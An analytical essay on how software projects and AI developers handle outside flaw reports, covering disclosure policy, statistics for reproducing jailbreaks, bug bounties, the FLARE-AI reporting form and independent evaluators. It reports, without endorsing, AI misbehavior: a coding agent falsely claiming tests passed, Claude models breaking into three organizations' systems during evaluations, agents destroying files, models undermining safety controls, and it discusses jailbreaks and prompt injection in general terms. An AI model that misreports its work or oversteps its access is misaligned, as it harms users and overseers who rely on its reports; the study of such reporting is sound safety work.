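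The kernel project decides whether to handle a report in public by how the flaw was found, while curl decides by how much damage the flaw could do. The difference matters most for severe flaws, such as the high-severity curl vulnerability that an Anthropic employee found using AI and the curl team confirmed in September. Under the kernel's rule, its existence would have become public immediately. The curl team withheld the details until it released the fix on October 14, and Stenberg planned to warn Linux distributors and paying customers beforehand.

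Severity seems a better test than AI use for deciding which reports to make public. Almost every security report to curl now involves AI, so a rule based on AI use would make nearly all of them public, including the few flaws for which secrecy matters most. Reporters who want privacy could also deny using AI, as people did when curl asked. But under the kernel's rule, maintainers don't have to judge severity before they know whether a report can be public. The kernel's separate treatment of reproducers would be a sensible addition to curl's policy.

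### Misjudged flaws and late updates

A team that posts a severe flaw by mistake can't make it secret again. Stenberg thinks this mistake is unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem. But a researcher may still misunderstand one. For example, an attack using September's flaw would most likely just have crashed curl, and a reporter who saw only the crash might honestly have rated the flaw as medium severity and posted it.

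Attackers can read the tracker too, and Stenberg concedes that the policy gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw. curl's last two releases before the policy came six weeks apart. At that pace, a flaw reported at a random moment and fixed in the next release would be public for three weeks on average before users could install the fix. For high and critical flaws, the team adds the fix to the public code no more than 48 hours before the release.

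The extra three weeks matter most to careful users. For someone who upgrades on release day, exposure to a publicly known flaw rises from at most two days to about three weeks. For someone who waits six months, it rises from about 26 weeks to 29. Careful users could apply the fix as soon as it reaches the repository, but they may not know it's there. curl makes a flaw public in its repositories immediately but sends the details to the CVE database only on release day, so most security tools won't warn anyone before then.

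Linux distributors have a similar problem. Obenour (2026) complains that they can no longer even wait for the next release and have to look through individual code changes. She would like Linux to adopt the policy of Xen, a project for running virtual machines, but thinks that would take more people.

As a compromise, a forum user posting as zmanion suggests giving the distributors' private mailing list a week's notice, or two at most, when a bug clearly affects security. If the news leaks, zmanion argues, the distributors are no worse off than if nobody had told them. That is true compared with silence, but a leak may reach only attackers, whereas a public warning would also reach defenders. Advance notice also takes time, so it makes more sense for a few serious flaws than for every minor one.

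Developers can't easily avoid this choice by publishing a fix without saying what it is for. Hyunwoo Kim tried this with a follow-up to Copy Fail, a Linux vulnerability. He shared the patch publicly but told only a closed list of engineers about the danger. Someone else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and published their findings, which ended the embargo. AI makes it easier to work out what a patch is for.

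### The first six weeks

curl's new policy got a hard test almost immediately, when OSS Scanner's 45 findings went onto the public tracker. Other people could now comment on the verdicts and send fixes, but some of the bugs were still waiting two weeks later, in full view. Most of the findings posed no security risk, so this was a mild test of the danger to users.

Reports had fallen sharply by late November. The policy may have helped, since people can now search the tracker before reporting. But reports had also fallen in August under the old rules, and curl still had a backlog of confirmed vulnerabilities in early December. There is no public sign that an attacker has used a flaw from the tracker, though such an attack would be hard to trace and six weeks is a short time.

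### A jailbreak is usable once published

Nobody seems to have tested a policy like curl's on jailbreaks, and there is reason to expect it to work less well for them. The text that demonstrates a jailbreak is also the attack, so anyone with access to the model can paste it in as soon as they read it, without having to turn a bug report into working code.

Maintainers could borrow the kernel's approach by announcing that a model gives a certain kind of harmful help, while keeping the exact prompt private. This would expose some duplicates and let others question the verdict. But a one-sentence description of the trick may be enough for someone to recreate it. Publication would also bring less help than it does for curl, because outsiders can't contribute fixes to a company's closed model.

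A warning about a jailbreak is also less useful to the people at risk than a warning about a bug in curl. Someone who uses curl can upgrade or stop using the affected feature. The victim of a jailbreak is often a third party, such as a person whose computer gets hacked with the model's help, and has no patch to install. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change its safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for users to update. The change may still miss a reworded version of the prompt, and it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

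The severity of a jailbreak would have to depend mainly on what the model's answer lets someone do. curl gives many flaws a low rating because they are hard to exploit, but a reliable jailbreak is easy to use by definition. A developer could probably publicly discuss a jailbreak that produces insults, but should keep one that produces working attack code private, at least until the developer has blocked it.

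It isn't clear how long that embargo should last. The kernel's 7-day limit starts only once a fix is ready, so a jailbreak without a reliable fix could stay secret indefinitely. A fixed limit such as the 90 days at Stanley's projects would prevent that, but it could force publication of an attack that still works.

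## Why flaws in AI models are harder to verify

A developer can't decide how long to keep a jailbreak secret until someone has confirmed that it works. With a good reproducer, someone can often confirm a bug in ordinary software in minutes. When OpenAI reports flaws that its tools have found in other people's code, it typically lists the affected versions and, where possible, adds a proof of concept. Anyone with the same version can run the proof of concept and should see the same memory error.

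A developer may fail to confirm a report about an AI model even when the report is true. For example, one user might report that a certain prompt gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions that its safeguards should block. Another might report that a coding agent said its tests had passed when it had never run them.

### Why running it again may not settle the matter

A chatbot chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. Some memory errors are intermittent too, especially those that depend on timing, but a developer can tell that a crash is possible by finding the line of code that uses memory the program has already released. Nobody can reliably confirm a jailbreak by inspecting the model, so the evidence has to come from running it.

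The recipient may also be testing a different system from the one the reporter used. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts, including staff at several AI developers, about how people report AI flaws. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, gives the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. Each product can add its own instructions and filters. The companies can change these at any time, and outsiders usually can't go back to an earlier version. If a jailbreak fails when the recipient tests it, it may never have worked, or someone may have changed a filter since the reporter tried it.

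A memory error breaks a rule that nobody disputes, but AI models have few such rules. Longpre's team defines a flaw as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", and people can argue at length about an implicit policy. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that a bounty program first needs a very clear definition of a bug, and that Microsoft had to extend its severity rules to cover AI.

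Agents are easier in this respect, because a developer can specify what an agent may access or change. GitHub asks people who report flaws in its coding agent to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that its changes went in without the required review. Developers can also specify what they don't count as a flaw. If a user lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

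Even an undisputed jailbreak may do little harm. Google (2023) excluded from its bounty harmful answers that were already available online, and OpenAI has a similar rule today. The person reviewing a report therefore has to know what else an attacker could easily find. In a subject such as biology, an expert may also have to judge whether the instructions would work, since a model can comply with a dangerous request but get the science wrong.

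Reports of deception are also hard to verify because a false statement alone doesn't show why the model made it. A coding agent that says the tests passed when it never ran them may have meant to mislead the user, or it may have confused planning to run them with having done so. The reporter can more easily support a claim limited to what the log shows, for example that in 12 of 40 runs the agent said the tests had passed without running them. The developer needs to fix that behavior whatever the cause, and has better tools than an outsider for finding the cause.

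Often only the developer has the transcript of what a model did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company reviewed its own test transcripts in July 2026 and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Someone at one of those organizations might have noticed an intrusion, but wouldn't have had the transcript showing how it happened.

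The models were only partly at fault. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in setting up a third party's test environment had given the models internet access, and they were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards. But Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A report that accurately described only the break-ins would not have shown which of these problems needed fixing.

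Longpre and colleagues point out that a flaw may also affect several developers' models at once. A bug can affect several software projects too, but they can often trace it to a shared library and fix it there. With models, it may be hard to tell whose flaw it is. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, but someone using Copilot may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in that model or in what Microsoft built around it.

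### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, three attempts have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of reproducing it at least once. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of a success in 3 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
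|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 5 |
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,995 |

For low success rates, the number of attempts needed is roughly three divided by the rate. A reviewer whose playbook allows three attempts would reject 86% of real jailbreaks that work 5% of the time. If a second reviewer made three more attempts, the two together would still miss 74%. Three failures in a row are good evidence only that the success rate is below about 63%.

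A jailbreak that rarely works can still be harmful, because an attacker can also try it 59 times. The developer can make repeated attempts harder by suspending accounts that keep sending dangerous requests. But this safeguard can also spoil the developer's own test by blocking the test account after ten attempts, so each attempt needs a new conversation and an account unaffected by earlier ones.

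A script can run 59 attempts on a chatbot in minutes, and someone could read all the answers in an hour, at a minute each. Testing an agent takes much longer. If a task takes the agent an hour, 59 attempts take 59 hours of running time, and the tester may have to restore the files and accounts involved before each one.

More attempts also mean more chances to misjudge an answer. If an automated grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it has a 45% chance of reporting at least one success in 59 attempts at a jailbreak that never works. A person should therefore read the apparent successes. Sending the request without the jailbreak the same number of times also helps. If the model answers that plain request 4% of the time, a jailbreak that succeeds 5% of the time adds very little.

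OpenAI requires an attack on a user's agent to work at least half the time. This rule avoids much of the work of verification by making a real attack easy to see, but checking whether an attack meets the threshold is harder. If a tester makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of failing. With 100 attempts and 50 required successes, the chance of either error falls to 3% or less.

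The threshold also leaves out attacks that could do a lot of damage. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 5% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 500 of them. A lower threshold would make sense for attacks that can reach many people, provided OpenAI can handle the extra testing.

### What a testable report contains

The recipient needs enough information to recreate the test and decide how often to repeat it.

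| What to include | What it allows the recipient to do |
|---|---|
| Model and version, product or interface, date and time, reporter's country | Find the system that produced the answer |
| Settings, any standing instructions, tools and uploaded files | Recreate the conditions |
| Full transcript and, for an agent, the log of its actions | See what led to the behavior |
| Number of attempts and number of successes | Choose how many attempts to make |
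| Grading rule | Count successes in the same way |
| Results of the plain request | See what the jailbreak adds |
| Expected behavior and the likely harm | Decide whether it is a flaw, and how serious |

Longpre and colleagues found that developers want to know the model, version, access channel and location, since local laws can matter, but that most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text field. Microsoft's rules for a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty that ran in February and March 2026 also required participants to explain how they expected the system to behave. This helps when there is no agreed specification, because it shows whether the reporter and the company disagree about what happened or about what should have happened.

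Transcripts are as easy to fake as other logs, but Microsoft asks for the conversation ID, which Copilot users can get by typing a short command. If Microsoft still has the conversation, it can quickly confirm that the model gave the answer, even if nobody can reproduce it. This doesn't work for a model that someone has downloaded and run on their own computer. It also doesn't prove that everything in the conversation is true. For example, a model may only pretend to run a user's code, and Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude such cases.

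The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes, because "it worked three times" could mean three out of three or three out of 300. Even three successes in 60 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 14%, so a recipient who makes 59 attempts may still fail to reproduce the flaw.

The count should also come from new attempts, made after the reporter has chosen which prompt to send. Suppose a reporter tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and each prompt has a true success rate of 5%. About a dozen will succeed three or more times by luck alone. If the reporter submits those and claims a success rate of at least 30%, the developer will find that they work far less often and may conclude that the reporter exaggerated.

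OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set its grading rule in advance. A single prompt had to get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. This leaves much less to argue about than a claim that a model "gave dangerous biological information", though someone still has to judge whether each answer is good enough.

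As with software, those who run a channel can fairly require more evidence from people who search for flaws with automated tools than from someone who gets one alarming answer during ordinary use. An ordinary user who repeats a dangerous request 59 times could have their account suspended, so they should only need to send a conversation ID and a short explanation, and the developer can run the repeats.

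If a developer can confirm from the logs that an agent destroyed someone's files, they shouldn't reject the report just because they can't reproduce the failure. One confirmed case proves that the agent can do it. Further attempts to reproduce the failure help the developer estimate how often it happens and test a fix.

### Thousands of variants with one cause

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a typical automated version, one model writes test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third program grades the answers. The first model then rewrites the most successful prompts and tries again. The process can run overnight and produce thousands of prompts that work, many of them versions of the same idea.

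Many variants of the same few flaws can be harder for a reporting channel to handle than slop, because every variant may pass a reproduction test. Testing each of 3,000 variants 59 times would take 177,000 attempts, yet the developer may need only a few fixes. Some reported successes will also be grading errors. If an automated search makes 10,000 attempts and its grader is wrong 1% of the time, it could produce about 100 false successes. Repeating those attempts may not reveal the errors, because the grader may make the same mistake about the same kind of answer every time.

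A recipient could start by grouping prompts with similar wording. This is quick but unreliable, because very different prompts can exploit the same weakness. Recording which safeguard failed for each prompt would be more informative. An input filter may have missed the request, the model may have complied when it should have refused, or an output filter may have missed the harmful answer. The recipient could then fully test a few variants from each group and keep the rest for later.

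Picking variants at random would be simpler but could miss a rare cause. If one cause accounts for 2% of the variants, a random sample needs 149 variants to have a 95% chance of including at least one with that cause. Variants that resemble no others are worth checking separately, since one of them may come from an unfamiliar weakness.

The best evidence that variants share a cause is that one fix stops them all. The developer can design the fix using half the variants and test it on the other half to see whether it works on unseen prompts. The developer should also check that the fix still allows harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would make all jailbreaks seem to have the same cause.

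Anthropic already groups some security reports this way. Its bounty program pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, so reporters gain nothing by splitting them up. In May 2026 it was working on a general fix for attacks that run commands in Claude Code without the user's permission, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft goes further and generally doesn't pay for whole categories of Copilot vulnerability while it looks for a broad remedy.

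Anthropic's rule seems safer because it depends on whether the fix will cover the reported flaw, and a category can contain unusual flaws that the fix won't cover. Under either rule, the company should retest the closed reports once the fix is ready and reopen any whose flaw remains.

### What AI developers pay for

The largest rewards are for security breaches and universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous topics. The Anthropic program in the table tested a system the company had not yet released.

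| Program | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (November 2026) | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $172,000, including bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | A severe, consistently reproducible safety problem | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak for biological risks | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, invitation only (2025) | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
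| Google AI bounty (October 2025) | An attack that changes a victim's account or data | $20,000, or up to $30,000 for an outstanding report |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty (April 2026) | A critical vulnerability of certain types | $30,000 |

Google's and Microsoft's rules depend mainly on what an attack achieves. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that Google excludes prompt injections (planted text that manipulates a model), jailbreaks and alignment issues, but pays for attacks that leak private data or steal the model's parameters. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives a higher maximum reward of $30,000. Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect no one's security except the attacker's.

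All four companies ask for evidence they can test. Anthropic requires reporters to check every vulnerability themselves and supply a working proof of concept. Microsoft requires a Copilot flaw to work on the latest version, and pays more for better reports. For one type of critical flaw, which it calls inference manipulation, it pays $8,000 for a high-quality report and $2,000 for a poor one. OpenAI's security bounty also pays extra for high-quality reports, according to Pogorelec.

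OpenAI's safety program pays the full $7,500 only for reports that also recommend a way to reduce the problem, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That is difficult for outsiders, who can't see how the model and its safeguards work.

Reports of bad model behavior that involves no security breach mostly go to unpaid channels. Anthropic generally takes them by email. Google asks users to submit them through a feature in each AI product and to include the model and context. Microsoft takes them through its ordinary security portal, where people select "AI derived harm". OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

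OpenAI's condition resembles its earlier reason for excluding model safety from its bounty altogether. In 2023 it said that safety issues were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It now pays for reports of some safety issues, but a model's tendency to mislead users in many situations could be far more serious than most bugs and still have no discrete fix.

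Google argues that a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content. An open offer to pay for every working jailbreak would be expensive, because a program can easily produce variants. But an unpaid feedback button gives researchers little reason to spend weeks measuring a subtle problem, and it mixes their careful reports with complaints about ordinary wrong answers.

Private jailbreak programs avoid some of these difficulties by paying well for a narrow test. Applicants to OpenAI's Bio Bounty give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026). They then attack a specified model and try to pass a test OpenAI has defined. Anthropic has offered similar rewards by invitation, up to $15,000 in a program announced in 2024 and $25,000 in a 2025 program. Such programs make reports much easier to verify, but they won't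 find dangers that nobody at the company thought to test for.

### Few figures on reports about models

None of the program rules or announcements described here gives the number of reports received about model behavior or the share the company confirmed. Infosecurity Magazine's count of 409 vulnerabilities from OpenAI's security bounty averages about 12 a month, but includes only reports that earned a reward. Microsoft's figure of around 10,000 submissions a month isn't specific to AI models.

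According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, researchers at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed more than 70 reports about AI products and earned over $400,000. That is roughly $5,700 per report, so many of them must have been valid. But these were selected researchers working on security flaws, so their success is little evidence of how well an open channel for jailbreaks would work.

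There is equally little evidence on how many reports about models come from AI. Anthropic's bounty rules let it close false or purely theoretical reports "written by AI", but they give no figure for how often it does so. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty and Microsoft's Copilot rules don't mention AI-written reports.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days but gives no such deadline for jailbreaks sent by email. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues from the security coordination center CERT, described several ways around Claude's safeguards in July. The researcher alleges that Anthropic doesn't answer emails from people who point out its mistakes, and that a jailbreak still works. This is one person's account, and an email could go unanswered because the inbox is flooded, too few people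 read it, or someone overlooked the message.

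## What this means for outside reporting of AI flaws

Most proposals for reporting flaws in AI models aim to bring in more reports. People who find a problem often don't know where to send it, and some fear legal trouble if they report it. Open-source maintainers have since seen the effects of receiving large numbers of reports, but AI developers haven't published comparable report counts, so any lessons for them are mostly inferred from software.

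### The case for outsiders

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI developers can't rely on their own staff and contractors to find serious flaws. Outsiders are far more numerous, use the models in settings the developer never considered, and have less reason to want a good result. The paper calls for standard flaw reports and agreed rules about what testing is allowed. It also recommends that developers accept reports on a wide range of flaws, promise not to punish good-faith research, and support a system that passes each report to everyone it concerns.

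Legal protection matters because testing a model's safeguards looks much like attacking it. A researcher who repeats a dangerous request 59 times may break the terms of service and lose their account. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to take action against people who follow its testing rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends extending such promises to people who test AI models in good faith.

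However, a company can waive only its own legal claims, not criminal liability. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues point out that if a model produces sexual images of children, even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

Safe harbors, in which developers promise not to sue researchers, will probably bring in more bad reports as well as more good ones. It would be a mistake to withdraw protection from anyone whose report turns out to be wrong, because honest researchers can't be certain in advance. Developers can keep their promise not to sue without reading every report.

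Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and the person who finds one currently has to fill in a separate form for each company. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes a coordination center that would tag reports and pass them to subscribers. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, for example, and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

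### Twelve reporting systems and a new one

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build something similar. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. They recorded which flaws and whose products each system covers, how it classifies problems, how much information it asks for, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. They also looked at whether the operator shares reports, allows public disclosure, and gives guidance on child abuse material.

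| Reporting system | Whose AI it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Its own | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Its own | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
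| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | Any | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Any | 7 | 29 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The team examined most of these forms in the second half of 2025, so some details may have changed. The OECD's framework was not yet open to the public.

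Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others, but the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who report flaws work with software companies. Recipients of reports said they needed to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, but only CERT and Google asked.

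FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. The team put every kind of flaw in scope, partly to avoid screening out real flaws at intake.

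At the end, FLARE-AI gives the reporter a machine-readable file, which they can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests who should receive it. It doesn't store the report, so the reporter controls where it goes. Several organizations have committed to receiving reports this way.

Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. These sessions tested whether people could fill in the form, but they couldn't show whether recipients would sort the reports faster or how many reports a live system would attract. Longpre and colleagues list the effects on reporting rates and triage as questions for future research.

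### One bad report, many recipients

FLARE-AI requires six of its 30 fields and makes the rest optional, as a compromise between reporters, who said long forms would put people off, and recipients, who wanted more information. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw and the results of repeated tests, which are often what a recipient needs most. Although a long form may deter people, a language model can fill in all 30 fields in seconds.

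Longpre and colleagues say little about the volume of reports. Some security researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs "could flood the system" and suggested comparing reports by meaning instead of exact wording. The paper's summary of major design changes doesn't include such a comparison. Longpre and colleagues also warn that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls, but they don't discuss reports that AI writes or submits.

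Because FLARE-AI protects privacy by not storing reports, it can't check whether a new report repeats an earlier one or whether the sender's last 50 were wrong. Each recipient has to make these checks separately.

If each report takes a developer three hours to handle, an invented jailbreak sent to eight developers would waste 24 hours. But sharing a genuine jailbreak with all eight would save the reporter from filling out seven more forms and would alert developers they might not have contacted. Broad distribution therefore makes sense for confirmed flaws but is risky as the default for unchecked reports.

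### Which remedies carry over

Requiring evidence carries over best to AI flaw reports, provided the requirements allow for a model's outputs varying. FLARE-AI already chooses later questions based on a reporter's earlier answers, so it could easily ask only people who use automated tools how many tests they ran. Some of them would claim to be ordinary users, but that claim would not be very convincing from an account that reported 50 alarming incidents in a week.

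Reputation helps rank reports from people who send many. It works badly for someone who may have only one thing to report, such as an employee who knows that their company ignored a dangerous test result, or a user whose agent deleted a colleague's files. The user can supply a conversation ID, which lets the developer check the story without needing the sender's record. That doesn't help the employee, because an ID can reveal who was using the account. A trusted intermediary could learn the employee's name, check what they know and pass on the report without identifying them.

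Deposits would be a mistake for most reports about model behavior. The reporter is usually unpaid. By the earlier calculation, which counts $1 for the effort of reporting, someone whose only reward is credit worth $20 needs to be 73% sure the report will be accepted before risking $50. Even a reporter who is sure the model misbehaved may lose the deposit. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the developer tries it three times, an honest reporter has an 86% chance of losing the deposit and would lose about $40 on average. Deposits are more reasonable in a well-paid jailbreak contest, but those contests already vet their applicants.

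Developers can't save much time by removing rewards, because most channels for reporting model behavior don't pay. A developer that wants fewer guesses could narrow its contests, as OpenAI did by setting five biology questions in advance.

A quota on reports would especially burden automated safety testing. If a researcher finds 3,000 prompts that trigger flaws overnight and can send only five, the developer loses information it could use to test a fix. It would be better to limit the number of separate flaws a researcher can report and allow all the variants of each one to be attached in a file. The researcher may group some variants wrongly, but the developer has to check the grouping anyway. The developer could also raise the limit for people whose earlier findings were confirmed.

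Fixed scope lists are riskier for AI than for ordinary software because nobody has a good list of the ways a model can misbehave. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts only three in its bounty, according to Longpre and colleagues. Developers can use such rules to decide which reports to pay for, but shouldn't use them to decide which to investigate, as HackerOne's triagers did with the Zendesk report. A developer could instead keep an "other" category that a person reads. Because that category would attract slop too, the developer might have to set aside a fixed number of hours a week to read reports picked from it at random.

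Public handling carries over only for minor weaknesses, and even then without the prompts, since publishing a jailbreak hands people the attack.

### When the developer is the judge

A developer that reviews reports about its own model has an incentive to reject them, because doing so avoids bad publicity and sometimes a payment. Confirming a report can also create legal duties. For example, California requires companies to tell the state about certain AI incidents within 15 days.

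Open-source maintainers also judge reports about their own work, but outsiders can check their judgments. Anyone can read curl's code and run a reproducer, and MITRE can question the project's refusal to assign a CVE number. With a closed model, the developer holds the logs and the old versions, and it largely decides what counts as a flaw. This can affect verdicts even when reviewers are honest. After three failed attempts to reproduce a flaw, a tired reviewer with a long queue can easily conclude that the reporter exaggerated. No study has measured how often this happens at AI companies.

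An independent coordinator could test reports before developers see them, merge duplicates, and audit a sample of the reports that developers reject. Suppose 100 reports arrive in a week, each concerning eight developers' models, and each report takes three hours to examine. If every report went straight to all eight developers, they would spend 2,400 hours in total examining them. A coordinator could examine them first in 300 hours, then send each developer one report per confirmed flaw.

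| What the 100 reports contain | Total hours without a coordinator | Total hours with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 15 valid reports of 15 different flaws | 2,400 | 660 |
| 100 valid reports of 20 different flaws | 2,400 | 780 |
| 100 valid reports of 100 different flaws | 2,400 | 2,700 |

The coordinator saves a lot of work if most reports are wrong or repeat each other. Automated red-teaming would often produce repetitive reports, with many versions of a few weaknesses. If every report describes a different real flaw, the coordinator only adds another review.

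A single coordinator's mistakes would also affect every developer at once. If each of the eight developers wrongly rejects a fifth of valid reports, an average of 1.6 developers leave a given flaw unfixed, but if their mistakes are independent, at least one developer will almost certainly confirm it. If a coordinator wrongly rejects a tenth of valid reports and all eight developers trust its decisions, the average falls to 0.8, but one real flaw in ten reaches no developer. Reporters should therefore keep the option of writing to a developer directly, and the coordinator's rejections need auditing.

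Parts of such a system already exist. CERT accepts reports about any AI system, and Akrites merges AI-found vulnerabilities in open-source software. Longpre and colleagues describe a 2024 trial at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received a description of the model's intended use. They prepared statistical evidence for their claims and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial suggested that outside review of AI flaws is feasible, but a conference event with prepared participants is much easier to run than a permanent public channel.

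A permanent coordinator would need reliable access to many companies' models, including recent older versions, and accounts that the companies won't suspend for repeated testing. It would also hold a collection of working attacks that criminals would like to steal. It couldn't force a developer to fix anything, but it could publish how many confirmed flaws each developer had left open after 90 days, without publishing the attack prompts.

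### Who would pay for a coordinator

The cost need not be large. If a coordinator examines 1,000 reports a month at three hours each and pays $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's figures, expert time would cost about $2.6 million a year. At 10,000 reports a month, roughly what Microsoft receives, it would cost $26 million. Tests of slow agents or dangerous biology would cost more, and computing, security and management would add to both figures.

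AI companies already plan to spend far more than this on outside evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, nearly 80 times the cost of the smaller coordinator's expert time.

The harder problem is keeping the coordinator independent of the companies that fund it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The same reasoning applies to a coordinator, because a developer that supplies most of the budget can threaten to leave after an embarrassing finding. A pool that many developers pay into would be safer, particularly if they commit the money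 for several years.

How a pool sets its fees also matters. Charging developers for each confirmed flaw would give them a new reason to dispute findings, and charging reporters would create the same problems as deposits. A flat contribution based on revenue avoids both problems, but companies could refuse to join unless a law required it. Government funding would not depend on companies joining and could support an existing body such as CERT, though reporters complaining about a government's own use of AI might not trust a coordinator that the government funds.

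### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently started bringing selected outsiders into their offices as embedded evaluators. The companies know these people and get only a few careful reports from them, so volume isn't a problem. Embedded evaluators can also see things that an outside reporter can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like July's attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

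In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

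METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than they usually learn when a company closes an outside report.

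OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. In a description quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI says that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

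Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

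The restrictions matter most for insiders, who are already poorly served by reputation scores. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets and prevent rumors, but they make the evaluators a poor route for an employee who wants to report the company in confidence.

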